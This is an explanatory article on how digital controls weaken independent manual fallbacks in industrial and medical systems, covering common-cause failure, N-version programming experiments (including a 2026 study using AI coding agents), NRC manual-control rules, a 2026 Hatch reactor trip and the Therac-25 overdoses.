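# How Digital Control Systems Erode Independent Manual Fallbacks

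## What a manual fallback is and how software came between people and machines

A manual fallback is a way for people to perform a function, or bring it to a safe state, when the normal control system has failed or can't be trusted. Examples include the handwheel on a motor-driven valve, the lever that opens a car door after the battery dies, and the substation switch that a line worker can operate by hand on site. For much of industrial history, such devices were the only way to run a machine. They became fallbacks when motors, then electronics and then software took over the routine work, and after that they remained only where someone chose to keep them.

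Many manual fallbacks did not survive. Manufacturers removed some to save money or weight, and routed others through the same computer whose failure they were supposed to cover. Others stayed in place, but the people who knew how to use them retired. Companies are now adding artificial intelligence to the same systems, which again raises the question of what people can still do by hand.

### From a handwheel to a networked valve

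Automated machines run on control loops. A sensor measures a physical property, such as the pressure in a pipe, and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a target, called the set point, and computes a command. An actuator, such as a valve, breaker or motor, carries out the command and changes the process, which changes the next reading. People monitor the loop on a display and adjust the set point from there. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes the loop this way in its 2023 *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*. Operational technology means computers and devices that monitor or control physical processes. The control layer consists of the sensors, controllers, networks, displays and actuators between a decision and the physical action.

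In its simplest form, a valve on a cooling-water pipe has a handwheel. A worker reads a gauge beside the pipe, sees that the pressure is too low and turns the wheel to raise it. The worker does the controller's job and also supplies the energy, which is how the *Valve Selection Handbook* defines a manually operated valve. *Valve Actuators*, part of a US Department of Energy (DOE) handbook for staff at nuclear facilities, notes that a handwheel can set the valve to any position but does not permit automatic operation.

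DOE describes the usual arrangement for a motor-operated valve, in which a fast, reversible electric motor turns the valve stem through a gear train that lowers the speed and raises the torque. Either a control system or a worker pressing a switch on the housing can start the motor. The valve keeps its handwheel, so if the motor or its power supply fails, a worker can engage the wheel with the gears and move the valve by hand. IEEE's *Motor Operated Valve (mov)* lists torque switches that cut the circuit before excess force damages the valve.

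The most modern version of the valve has a motor and a network connection but no local switch or handwheel. A person in a control room, perhaps in another city, clicks on a picture of the valve. The click sends a command over the network to a controller, which runs its checks and starts the motor. A sensor then reports the new position, and the software updates the picture. If the controller crashes, nobody can move the valve or see its position, unless someone kept a gauge on the pipe that shows it.

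The pipe and the valve body have not changed, but a person now needs a working display, network, controller and motor to move the valve, and electricity for all of them, instead of just a wheel and a stem.

### Why designers digitize

NIST attributes the spread of digital controls to improvements in cost and performance. Some processes need faster or more regular timing than people can reliably deliver, with control loops that may repeat every few milliseconds. Digital controls also let one control centre watch and operate an entire pipeline or power grid without sending anyone out. Software prevents some human errors too, because a program runs the same checks at any hour.

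Saving weight and space is also a reason to replace mechanical links in vehicles. In by-wire control, a pedal, wheel or handle sends an electronic signal and has no mechanical link to what it moves. An electric cable weighs less than the shaft or hydraulic line it replaces. Steer-by-wire, in which a car's steering wheel has no mechanical connection to the road wheels, also permits new interior designs, according to ISO's international standard *Road vehicles — Steer-by-wire systems — System safety guidelines* (2026).

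Most of these reasons justify adding a motor and a controller, but not removing the handwheel. A motor-driven valve can be operated remotely and still have a wheel. Designers remove the wheel because it costs money, needs maintenance and may go unused for years. Steering is a harder case because the mechanical link itself accounts for the weight and bulk that the designer wants to eliminate.

### Stopping a process and continuing it

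When operators lose the use of the controller, they may want to stop the process, or they may need to keep it running without the computer. These often require different equipment, and many systems provide only a way to stop. That may be enough on a fuel line, where closing the valve puts out the burner, but closing the valve on a cooling-water pipe could be the most dangerous thing to do.

Engineers call a system fail-safe if it is designed so that a failure leads to a safe state, often a stop. A fail-operational system continues its function after a failure, usually through redundant equipment. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) compared published definitions in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* and found that usage varies a good deal. They proposed a stricter scheme based on three checks, made in order: whether the system is still in a safe state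 after a given fault, whether it still performs its function, and whether its performance has dropped below normal.

| Behaviour after the fault | Safe state? | Function continues? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | Yes | Yes, at normal performance or better | One of two steering motors dies and the other can supply all the torque the car needs |
| Fail-degraded | Yes | Yes, below normal performance | An engine in "limp home" mode, which lets the driver finish the trip slowly |
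| Fail-safe | Yes | No | A faulty steering motor that stops applying torque |
| Fail-unsafe | No | Irrelevant | Steering lost at motorway speed |

The same fault can have different labels at different levels of a system. A steering motor that goes slack is fail-safe as a motor, while the steering system around it may be fail-operational. Stolte and colleagues also insist that a label applies only to a stated combination of faults. A single combination the designers did not cover is enough to invalidate a claim about the whole system. By their standard, most manual fallbacks that keep a process running are degraded modes, because a worker turning a wheel is slower than a motor.

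After a steering fault, a steer-by-wire car has to keep steering on its remaining redundant channels until it reaches a safe state, because a car without steering cannot stop safely in its lane. ISO counts the car as safe once it has slowed to 10 km/h or less and warned the driver. Relying on the driver's reflexes is risky because, ISO notes, drivers who lose steering tend to turn the wheel further instead of braking at once. ISO also acknowledges that nobody yet has experience of steer-by-wire in widespread use in mass-market cars.

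Industrial operators can often plan for more stages. NIST recommends that OT systems degrade gracefully, for instance from full automation to an emergency mode in which operators do more, and then to fully manual operation. Being able to reach that last stage makes a large difference in a crisis. Philipp Reisinger, in SBA Research's *The Limits to Digitalization* (2022), contrasts two cyberattacks. Norsk Hydro, an aluminium producer, kept part of its production running without its digital systems. Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel in the United States, stopped deliveries in 2021 although the attack had not reached its OT network, supposedly because it depended on a billing system on the office network.

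### The argument for keeping analogue safeguards

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who advised the government on cyber threats, made an early and influential case that older controls have a value of their own. In *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit* (2014), he argued that the features that make digital systems useful also make them insecure. Concentrating data makes it more efficient to use but also to steal, and equipment that responds flexibly to instructions also responds to an intruder's. Danzig therefore wanted the government to deliberately give up some digital benefits in systems that national security depends on. According to the summary in Just Security's *New Cybersecurity Primer by the Center for a New American Security*, he proposed simpler systems that do less, diverse backups, investment in graceful degradation, and the use of people and other "out-of-band (i.e.,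 non-cyber) factors".

The worry is common-cause failure, in which one event or defect disables several supposedly separate paths at once. In a 2015 talk, *Why Digital Systems Weaken Resilience and 6 Steps to Offset That*, Danzig granted that digital systems help people see what is happening in an emergency, move resources and diagnose faults. But they also give previously independent processes a shared point of failure, and an attacker can make those processes fail together, possibly without warning.

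In an interview published as *Danzig: Analog has value in countering cyber threats* (Walsh 2015), Danzig accepted that power companies would run their operations digitally, but asked regulators to ensure that at least some safety systems stayed analogue. He argued that an analogue gauge is worth having even if it controls nothing, because an attacker who has taken over the computer cannot also falsify what the operators see. A person can serve the same purpose. Danzig gave the example of a system that issues new passwords automatically but calls in a human reviewer when requests reach ten times their usual number. He did not expect analogue equipment to keep intruders out or protect confidential data, and thought that a determined, well-funded attacker would still get through.

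In *A Rubicon*, the security researcher Daniel Geer claimed that old manual mechanisms almost never fail in the same way, while software mechanisms almost always do. Geer offers this more as a prudent assumption than as a measurement, and it has exceptions. Two handwheels in the same flooded basement, for example, fail together. His economic argument is harder to dismiss. Society has already paid for the manual equipment that still exists, so keeping it costs far less than rebuilding it after a disaster. Geer wanted an analogue option that stays accessible and in continuous use, which takes much more than leaving old equipment in place.

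Marx reached a similar view in *Is Digital Always Better?*, drawing on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents become harder to foresee as the parts of a system interact in more ways. Replacing a power plant's analogue devices with networked computers adds such interactions even if the plant has no internet connection, because an error on one machine can bring down others. In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Leveson (2019) credited conservative engineering and the avoidance of needlessly complex software in nuclear command and control with helping to prevent catastrophe. This is plausible but difficult to test, because there is no record of what would have happened under a different approach.

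Some analogue safeguards work without a person. SBA Research gives the example of a weight on a spring inside a spinning machine. As the speed rises, the weight moves outward, and at the limit it trips a relief valve that vents the driving steam. No software command can change the stiffness of the spring. However, this kind of device only stops the machine, and people are still needed to run the machine by hand. Reisinger lists the obstacles to manual operation: too few staff, forgotten methods, remote sites that nobody can reach quickly in an emergency, and suppliers that no longer sell the equipment or its spare parts. He concludes that analogue fallbacks suit only the most critical processes. By then, the US Congress had backed a trial of such fallbacks for the power grid.

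### Six conditions for a working fallback

Those obstacles show how little the mere presence of a handwheel guarantees. A manual fallback works only if all of the following hold.

1. The path physically exists. The networked valve with no wheel and no local switch fails here, however skilled the staff.
2. It shares no failed component with the main path. Two control paths are independent with respect to a failure if that failure cannot disable both. A push-button beside the valve looks like a separate path, but if it only sends a signal to the same controller, it dies with the controller.
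3. It has authority over the automation. An override is a human command that takes precedence over the automation, and it may or may not travel through the same computer. An interlock, which is a device or program that blocks a dangerous action unless a required condition holds, can get in the way: if a broken sensor wrongly reports danger, the interlock may refuse the very command that would help. A worker also gains little by opening a valve that the motor promptly closes again.
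4. People can find and reach it, in the dark or in smoke if need be, and without a tool that someone keeps in another building.
5. It can carry the load in the time available. NIST warns that workers may have to travel to a remote site and that human responses may be slower than automatic ones. One person can manage one valve. Two hundred valves in ten minutes is another matter.
6. Someone has the skill and the information to use it. The worker at the wheel has to know which way to turn it and when to stop, and if the only pressure reading was on the display that has just gone dark, practice alone will not supply it.

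Whether a fallback meets these conditions depends on what has gone wrong. The handwheel on the motor-driven valve still works in a power cut or when an intruder has taken over the control room. It is no use if the stem has jammed, because the motor and the wheel turn the same stem.

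## What makes two control paths independent

Whether two control paths are independent depends on the failure. The handwheel on a motor-driven valve still works in a power cut, but a jammed stem stops both the handwheel and the motor from moving the valve.

Control paths can be redundant and diverse without being independent. Redundancy means having more copies than the job needs, and diversity means having copies with different designs. Two identical electric pumps are redundant, so if a bearing wears out in one, the other carries on. But a power cut stops both, and a design flaw may do the same. Replacing one with a diesel pump from another maker adds diversity and removes both weaknesses. If the two pumps draw from one tank, though, an empty tank still leaves the plant without water. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*,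 mention an aircraft crash in which a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

### What control paths commonly share

Electric power is the most obvious shared component. Two controllers on one circuit lose power together, as does any screen on that circuit that would have shown the loss. A shared network has a similar effect, because a command and the reading that confirms it often travel over the same cables. Shared sensors are harder to notice. If two controllers use the same faulty pressure gauge, their readings will match even though both are wrong.

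Physically separate control paths can still share a defect through their software or specifications. Computers that run the same program on the same inputs make the same mistakes, however many there are. Having two teams write different programs can avoid this, but if both teams work from the same specification, both programs may contain its errors. Maintenance staff can also introduce the same fault into separate paths, for instance when a technician misreads a procedure and miscalibrates each sensor in turn.

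Nuclear plants in the United States separate control systems from protection systems more thoroughly than most industries do. The National Research Council's *Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (1997) defines control systems as those that run the plant and protection systems as those that shut it down when it leaves preset limits. The two generally share no hardware, software, power supplies, cooling water or ventilation. They may share some sensors if those sensors meet the quality standard for safety equipment. Other process industries apply a similar principle in safety instrumented systems.

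For redundancy, a protection system typically has four parallel channels, any two of which can trip the reactor. A single failed channel therefore can't prevent a shutdown or cause a needless one, and technicians can test a channel while the plant runs. For diversity, the plant can stop the nuclear reaction either by inserting control rods or by injecting a liquid that absorbs neutrons. Designers also arrange for any given accident to produce at least two different warning signals. For example, a loss of coolant flow produces both high temperature and high pressure. In the modern digital design that the National Research Council illustrates, operators also have manual trips that bypass every microprocessor.

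### What sharing costs: the beta-factor model

Engineers use the beta-factor model to estimate how much shared causes of failure reduce the benefit of a second path. The model assumes that each of two paths fails with probability *p* when needed, and that a fraction *β* of those failures come from a cause that disables both.

The probability of a shared failure is then *βp*. Each path also has a probability of (1 − *β*)*p* of failing on its own, so the probability that both happen to do so is that figure squared. Operators lose both paths in either case:

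P(both fail) ≈ (1 − *β*)²*p*² + *βp*

The sum slightly overcounts because both events could happen at once, but this is too rare to matter. With *p* = 0.01 and *β* = 0.1, the first term is 0.000081 and the second is 0.001. The total is about 0.0011, about eleven times the 0.0001 that fully independent paths would give.

| Arrangement | *p* | *β* | Chance of losing every path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent paths | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 |
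| Two paths with some shared failures | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.0011 |
| Three paths, where the shared cause disables all three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.0010 |
| Two paths with fewer shared failures | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0002 |
| Two paths, each ten times as reliable | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |

Adding a third copy barely helps, because the shared cause disables it too. Removing most of the shared causes cuts the risk by more than 80%. Making each path ten times as reliable cuts it even more, but nearly all the remaining risk then comes from shared failures. As a rule of thumb, shared failures cause most of the risk once *β* is larger than *p*, so they matter most in systems built from very reliable parts.

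*β* is hard to estimate because joint failures are rare. A single average also hides large differences between causes. For two handwheels in one basement, *β* is close to 1 in a flood and close to 0 for a worn bearing. It is also close to 1 for a design defect in two computers that run the same program. The model assumes that failures occur at random, so it does not cover attackers who try to disable both paths.

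### Separately written software

Hardware copies tend to wear out at different times, so a spare part is useful. Software instead fails when an input triggers a mistake that has been there from the start. To address this, computer scientists in the 1970s proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write a program from the same specification, all the versions run side by side, and a voter takes the majority result. If the versions fail independently, the chance that all of them fail together shrinks with each version added.

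Some engineers relied on this idea in the 1980s. The Airbus A310 ran two different programs to control the slats and flaps on its wings, and disconnected the system if their outputs differed too much. Swedish railways turned signals red when two programs disagreed. Both designs respond safely to a disagreement, but they offer no protection if the two programs make the same mistake.

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in an experiment published in 1986. They gave the same specification to 27 students, 9 at a university in Virginia and 18 at one in California, and told them not to discuss it with each other. Each student wrote a Pascal program that read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. To enter the experiment, a program had to pass 200 random tests. Each program got a different set so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from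 all of them. The researchers then ran the 27 programs on one million random cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program. Each program produced 241 outputs per case, and a single wrong output counted as a failure.

Of the 27 programs, six never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, while independent failures would have produced about 127, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). In two cases, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson calculated a z-score, the distance from the expected result in units of ordinary random variation, of 100.51. A score above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

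In their counts, an average program failed about 700 times in the million cases, and an average pair failed together about 13 times, so a pair shared only about 2% of its failures. Independent programs with the same failure rates would have failed together about 0.4 times, so this small overlap made a joint failure roughly 35 times as likely.

Students who had never met made the same mistakes. Several checked whether three points lie on a straight line by calculating the angle between them. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Knight and Leveson attributed these faults to the difficulty of the problem and gaps in the students' mathematics rather than to the specification.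 The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same mistakes as others.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped invent N-version programming, and several of his former students at UCLA rejected the result. They argued that the experiment's student programmers had followed no disciplined method and had tested their work too little, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited a UCLA experiment with six versions, in which the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

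In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs were at least as reliable as the UCLA programs with published failure rates. They also objected that the six-version study had counted identical faults instead of joint failures. Different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and in their own experiment even faults in unrelated parts of the programs had done so. UCLA's specification was also 64 pages long and prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left the teams less room to differ.

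The strongest evidence for their position came from a separate experiment with 20 programs written at four universities. David Eckhardt of NASA led the analysis, published as *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, and one of the critics, John Kelly, took part. The programmers used a method close to UCLA's, and their programs did not fail independently either.

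The critics were right that a few hundred lines of student code cannot settle the matter for all software, but Knight and Leveson had said so themselves. They also hadn't claimed that voting was useless. In their data, voting among three programs cut the average failure rate from 0.0007 to 0.00004. That is a large gain, though independent failures would have cut the rate to about 0.000001. Nobody had shown by controlled experiment that a stricter process would close this gap.

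Such an experiment may be impossible for the most demanding uses. US aviation rules in effect allow critical systems about one failure in a billion hours, or more than 100,000 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that testing cannot justify assuming independent failures at that level, and that the other arguments for that assumption are too weak to replace testing.

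Two studies from 2026 examined the same question with AI in place of programmers. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI agents from several companies and obtained 48 programs that passed the 200 acceptance tests. In a million cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected. Using different languages made almost no difference. The Shape of Code counted 426 joint failures among the Pascal programs alone and 424 each among the Python and Rust programs, so nearly all the troublesome inputs made programs fail in every language. Ron and colleagues traced many of these failures to hard or ambiguous passages in the specification. Voting still helped a good deal, reducing the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Of the 17,296 possible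 groups, 11,844 never failed.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit across 224 programming problems and twelve AI models. Voting among five programs raised the share of correct solutions from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain that independence would have allowed. When the programs came from a single model, that figure fell below 30%.

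A backup controller with a separately written program is better than a copy of the main controller, but it is only partly independent. A switch wired straight to a motor contains no program, so a programming mistake cannot disable it. Designers lose that protection when they remove such hardware and rely on software alone, as the makers of the Therac-25 radiation machine did.

### The US nuclear rules on manual controls

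The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had to decide how much independence to require when reactor designers moved protection systems onto computers. One defect in identical software could disable all four channels at once. In 1993 the Commission adopted a four-point position, usually cited as SRM-SECY-93-087. NRC's *Relevant Text from the Staff Requirement Memorandum to SECY-93-087* sets out what a company must do to get a design approved:

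1. Assess whether the design has enough layers of defence, and enough diversity, to withstand common-mode failures.
2. Analyse each such failure in combination with each accident in the plant's safety report, and show that the design is diverse enough to cope.
3. Where a common-mode failure could disable a safety function, provide a different means of performing that function or another one, with documented reasons why the same failure is unlikely to affect it.
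4. Provide displays and controls in the main control room with which operators can start critical safety functions by hand and monitor them. This equipment must be independent of the safety computer and different from it in design.

The last point covers information as well as action. It also calls for "system-level" controls that let operators start a whole safety function without working each pump and valve separately.

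The Commission dropped its staff's proposed requirement for safety-grade equipment, which the National Research Council says can cost ten times as much as the commercial equivalent. The staff also wanted the controls hardwired, meaning that dedicated wires would carry the signal, but the Commission kept this only as general guidance, to apply where practical. A control can therefore count as manual, independent and diverse under the policy even if it sends its signal through a second computer.

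Showing that a design meets these requirements was a separate problem. *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* (Preckshot, 1994) describes a procedure for finding weak points in computer-based protection systems before a common-mode failure exposes them.

### The industry's objection and the 2023 revision

Plant owners object that the policy makes them pay for a second system and complicates the plant. Engineers have to design and test the extra equipment, technicians maintain it, and operators train on it. It can also break down or give a reading that conflicts with the main display. Knight and Leveson support the point about complexity, noting that redundancy can lower a system's overall reliability because it adds components that can fail.

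The industry also argues that strict rules delay useful upgrades. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), its trade association, has called for digital changes "without undue regulatory burden". The main example in NEI's *NRC Moves to Boost Nuclear Plant Digital Upgrades* is a pair of power stations in the Carolinas that automated control of steam generator water levels at low power. Operators had done this by hand, which was tricky enough that they sometimes tripped the reactor. This is a good argument for automating a routine task, but it does not show that operators can do without a separate way to start emergency cooling.

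Perry Pederson, writing for the security firm Langner, reports that an NEI executive at an NRC conference called the slow move to digital equipment "shameful". Pederson replied that old analogue protection systems have one big advantage in that hackers cannot attack them. Like Danzig, he favoured digital systems for most purposes and analogue ones as the last line of defence.

NRC staff reaffirmed the 1993 position in 2018, but in 2022 they asked the Commission to let companies use risk estimates to justify a design. While the staff were working on the change, Campbell sent them a white paper on NEI's behalf (*Digital Instrumentation and Control Common Cause Failure Policy Considerations*, 2022). The Commission approved a revised policy, SRM-SECY-22-0076, in May 2023, and Veil passed it on to the staff (*Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures in Digital Instrumentation and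 Control*, 2023).

Companies can now match the depth of their analysis to the risk. They can also address a potential common-cause failure with measures other than diversity if they show that those measures are adequate. They must still provide a diverse backup when the failure poses a significant risk and no other measure has proved sufficient. The marked-up text in NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems* shows that the Commission tightened some of the staff's wording. The staff had written that an assessment "may" demonstrate that a failure is preventable, tolerable or insignificant, and the Commission changed "may" to "must".

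The policy still requires independent manual controls, but a company may now propose a different approach if its design is comparably safe. How much this weakens the requirement depends on what reviewers accept. They use Branch Technical Position 7-19, which NRC's *Final Revision to Standard Review Plan Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) aligned with the new policy. During an earlier revision, NRC staff rejected a commenter's request to limit the guidance to digital safety systems.

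### Hatch Unit 1: one network for controls and displays

A shutdown at a nuclear plant in Georgia shows what can happen when controls and displays share a network. On 23 April 2026, Unit 1 of the Edwin I. Hatch plant was running at full power when the valves that feed steam to its turbine closed over about a minute. Steam backed up, reactor pressure rose, and the reactor tripped automatically at 14:08. NRC's *Event Notification Report for April 24, 2026* (2026) lists the cause as unknown at the time. The other systems responded normally, operators stabilized the plant, and nobody was harmed.

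The cause was a network switch, a device that passes messages between computers. *When digital communications became safety-critical*, by Joe Weiss and Iadonisi, describes the findings of an NRC inspection report from July. About 40 minutes before the trip, plant staff had replaced a failed switch in the turbine's control network. The new switch's Rapid Spanning Tree Protocol, which detects and blocks network loops, was turned off. Messages circulated around a loop and multiplied until they overwhelmed the network.

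This data storm disrupted communication with the turbine controller, and the steam valves closed. It also slowed or froze the turbine displays and alarms in the control room, so operators did not notice the moving valves and rising pressure in time to intervene. The controller and displays were separate equipment, but they were not independent, because a single network failure could disrupt both. A spare controller or a second screen on the same network would have added redundancy but remained vulnerable to the same failure.

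The reactor protection system was independent of this failure, and it worked. The NRC's policy on manual controls concerns critical safety functions, whereas NEI lists turbine control among the nonsafety systems that plants have been digitizing for 20 years. The policy therefore did not fail at Hatch, but the event shows that operators can lose both the controls and the displays of an important system outside the policy's main focus.

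Weiss and Iadonisi recommend sensors that report to operators without using the control network. At Hatch, such a sensor could have revealed the rising pressure, but it might not have prevented the shutdown. Operators would have had about a minute to notice the reading, work out the cause and act, and they would have needed a way to hold the valves open without the network. Testing the replacement switch carefully might have helped more. According to Weiss and Iadonisi, the inspection report indicates that the plant had not tested it adequately, so a single maintenance job put the same fault into the controls and the displays.

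## Replacing hardware safeguards with software: the Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine that treated cancer with electrons or X-rays. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, brought it to market in late 1982, and hospitals in the United States and Canada installed eleven. Between June 1985 and January 1987, these machines gave six patients massive overdoses, and three of them died from the effects. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits, letters and government files, but they had little information about how AECL wrote and tested the software.

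The safeguards AECL left out were mostly interlocks, not manual controls, but they served a similar purpose because they would work even when the computer was wrong.

### Two beams and one turntable

A medical accelerator speeds up electrons and aims them directly at shallow tumours. For deeper tumours, it fires the electrons at a target, which gives off X-rays to treat them.

The raw electron beam was dangerously concentrated. In electron mode, magnets swept it across the treatment area. In X-ray mode, a cone-shaped filter below the target evened out the X-rays, but it absorbed so much of them that the machine needed about 100 times the electron current used in electron mode. A turntable rotated the equipment for each mode into the beam's path. A third turntable position, called field light, held a mirror and a lamp that showed the operator where the beam would land. The machine was never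 meant to fire in that position. If it fired at X-ray strength without the target and filter in place, the patient would get a huge overdose.

The earlier Therac-20 had the same two modes. AECL and a French company, CGR, based it on an accelerator that hospitals already used without a computer, and they kept that machine's hardware safeguards. Independent circuits monitored the sweeping of the electron beam and kept the beam off if something was wrong, and mechanical interlocks checked the rest of the machine. According to Leveson and Turner, the computer "merely added convenience".

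AECL designed the Therac-25 around a computer from the start. Three small switches sensed the turntable's position and sent signals to the computer, where software determined whether the beam could fire. The same program moved the turntable and checked that it had moved correctly. Because the computer could do the monitoring, AECL chose not to duplicate all the old hardware safeguards. Leveson and Turner note that companies were increasingly making this choice, either to save money or because they trusted software more than hardware.

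One programmer wrote the Therac-25's code over several years, starting from the software of the Therac-6, an older X-ray machine. AECL's safety analysis of March 1983 left out programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. AECL put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion, without justifying the number.

### A correction made within eight seconds

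The first fault injured two patients at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, in the spring of 1986. The program ran several routines at once, which shared information through common variables. Leveson and Turner reconstructed the sequence from AECL's description:

1. The operator typed "x" for X-ray by mistake, filled in the other fields and reached the command line at the bottom of the screen. The keyboard routine then marked data entry as complete.
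2. The set-up routine looked up the beam settings for X-rays and began adjusting a group of magnets that bend the beam, which took about eight seconds.
3. The operator noticed the mistake, moved the cursor up, changed "x" to "e" for electrons and returned to the command line, all within those eight seconds.
4. The set-up routine missed the change. It looked for edits only while a particular flag was on, and it switched the flag off after the first of several short delays.
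5. Another routine did pick up the change and moved the turntable to the electron position.
6. The set-up routine finished, found data entry marked as complete and moved on.

The screen and the turntable were now set for electrons, but the beam still had its X-ray settings. The program apparently had no check for this mismatch.

Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which of two routines finishes first. A slow typist would not have triggered it, but the Tyler operator was experienced and fast. Mistyping "x" was common because most treatments used X-rays.

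### A counter that returned to zero

The second documented fault was in a different part of the program and caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. The operator had turned the turntable to the field-light position to check the patient's alignment. The next step was to press a "set" button to move the turntable to the treatment position.

While the program waited, it repeated a test routine several hundred times. Each pass added one to a variable called Class3. A second routine checked the turntable's position and blocked the beam if the position was wrong, but the program skipped this check whenever Class3 was zero.

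The variable Class3 occupied a single byte, which can hold only the numbers 0 to 255, so adding one returned it to zero on every 256th pass. According to Leveson and Turner, the operator pressed "set" at exactly that moment. The program skipped the check and turned on the full 25-million-electron-volt beam, which struck the mirror instead of the X-ray target. AECL corrected the fault by setting Class3 to a fixed nonzero value on each pass.

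### What the operator saw

When the machine fired at the first Tyler patient, it shut down almost at once and displayed "Malfunction 54". A sheet on the machine described this only as a "dose input 2" error. An AECL technician later testified that it meant the dose had been either too high or too low. The console showed that the patient had received only 6 of the 202 units prescribed. This reading was falsely low because the radiation had overwhelmed the ion chambers that measured the dose.

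The console also displayed "treatment pause". The Therac-25 required a full reset after a "suspend", its other kind of stop, but after a "pause" the operator could press the "P" key to resume treatment with the same settings, up to five times. *System Safety*, a teaching text on the case, attributes this feature to the beam's tendency to drift slightly "out of tune", which would otherwise have forced a full reset each time. At one clinic, the machine reported an average of 40 low-dose faults on some days. The Tyler operator had also been told in training that the machine had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible. The operator pressed "P", which was the normal response to a pause.

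The patient was already getting up from the table after the first burst when the second one struck. The operator sat outside the shielded room and normally watched and listened through monitors, but that day the video display was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. The operator therefore had no sign of trouble except from the computer until the patient pounded on the door.

The operator could have stopped the treatment at any time but had no reason to. Leveson and Turner argue that a company can't expect operators to catch software errors unless it gives them a way to detect those errors.

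### Six overdoses and the maker's replies

A typical single treatment was about 200 rads, the unit doctors used to measure radiation doses. A dose of 500 rads to the whole body kills about half the people who receive it. The overdoses hit smaller areas of the body, and the figures below are estimates.

| Date and place | Estimated dose in rads | Effect on the patient | AECL's response |
|---|---|---|---|
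| June 1985, Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000 | Lost a breast and the use of an arm | Told the hospital's physicist that the suspected fault was impossible |
| July 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip damage; died of cancer that November | Blamed a turntable switch, though it could not reproduce the failure |
| December 1985, Yakima, Washington | Unknown, but lower than in the 1987 case | Chronic skin ulcer, later repaired by surgery | Wrote that no malfunction could have caused the injury |
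| March 1986, Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Paralysis; died five months later | Found no fault and suggested an electrical problem |
| April 1986, Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 when AECL reproduced the fault | Brain damage; died three weeks later | Confirmed the editing fault after the hospital showed how to trigger it |
| January 1987, Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died in April from complications | Found the counter fault |

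Nobody knows which software errors, if any, caused the first three overdoses. A US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) official thought the counter fault probably caused the one in Hamilton.

AECL's confidence also misled the hospitals. After changing the turntable switches in 1985, the company announced that it had improved safety by a factor of at least 100,000. Yakima's physicist later cited that figure as a reason the staff had ruled out the machine as the cause of their first patient's burns. In *Medical Devices*, Leveson suspects that AECL multiplied the switch's failure rate by those of other interlocks, which is valid only if the failures are independent.

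AECL also declined to install an independent check on the turntable's position. In September 1985, a consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended a potentiometer, a simple electrical position sensor, to verify the position without the computer. Canada's radiation regulator asked for such a device in November, and the clinic's lawyer did the same in January 1986. The regulator also wanted every dose-rate fault to force a full reset, but AECL only cut the permitted retries from five to three.

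Fritz Hager, the physicist at Tyler, found the editing fault by working with the operator until they could reproduce Malfunction 54. Hager had to practise before he could type fast enough to trigger it. AECL then sent hospitals a letter telling them to pull the cap off the "cursor up" key and tape its contacts open. The FDA rejected the letter as inadequate because it described neither the defect nor the danger.

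### The corrective plan

The FDA declared the Therac-25 defective in May 1986. After the second Yakima accident, it also had AECL advise hospitals to stop routine treatment, and that advice stood until August 1987. In an internal memo from February 1987, an FDA director explained that correcting the two known errors was not enough because the agency could not find every way the software might fail. The director was not convinced the software was free of other dangerous faults.

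AECL's final plan, the fifth revision, combined software corrections with new hardware. Its most important addition was a single-pulse shutdown circuit. The accelerator fired in rapid pulses, and the existing monitor cut the power only after three high readings in a row, which took about 0.3 seconds. At Tyler that was long enough for a massive overdose. The new circuit stopped the beam after one high pulse and did not depend on the software.

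The plan also included the potentiometer, which gave operators a visible reading of the turntable's position. A hardware interlock would keep the beam off if the turntable was in the field-light position or between positions, and another would ensure that the target and filter were in place for X-rays. After any dose-related fault, operators would have to re-enter the whole prescription. They would also have to hold down a foot switch while certain machine parts moved.

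These safeguards covered different hazards. A check that the turntable was in a permitted position would not have helped at Tyler, because the turntable was correctly set for electrons. The single-pulse circuit would have limited the Tyler overdoses, but it took its readings from ion chambers, and the field-light position had none. It is unclear how well the circuit would have worked at Yakima, although an AECL manager told the FDA that the changes planned after Tyler would have prevented that accident. The turntable interlock, which the FDA demanded afterwards, protected more directly.

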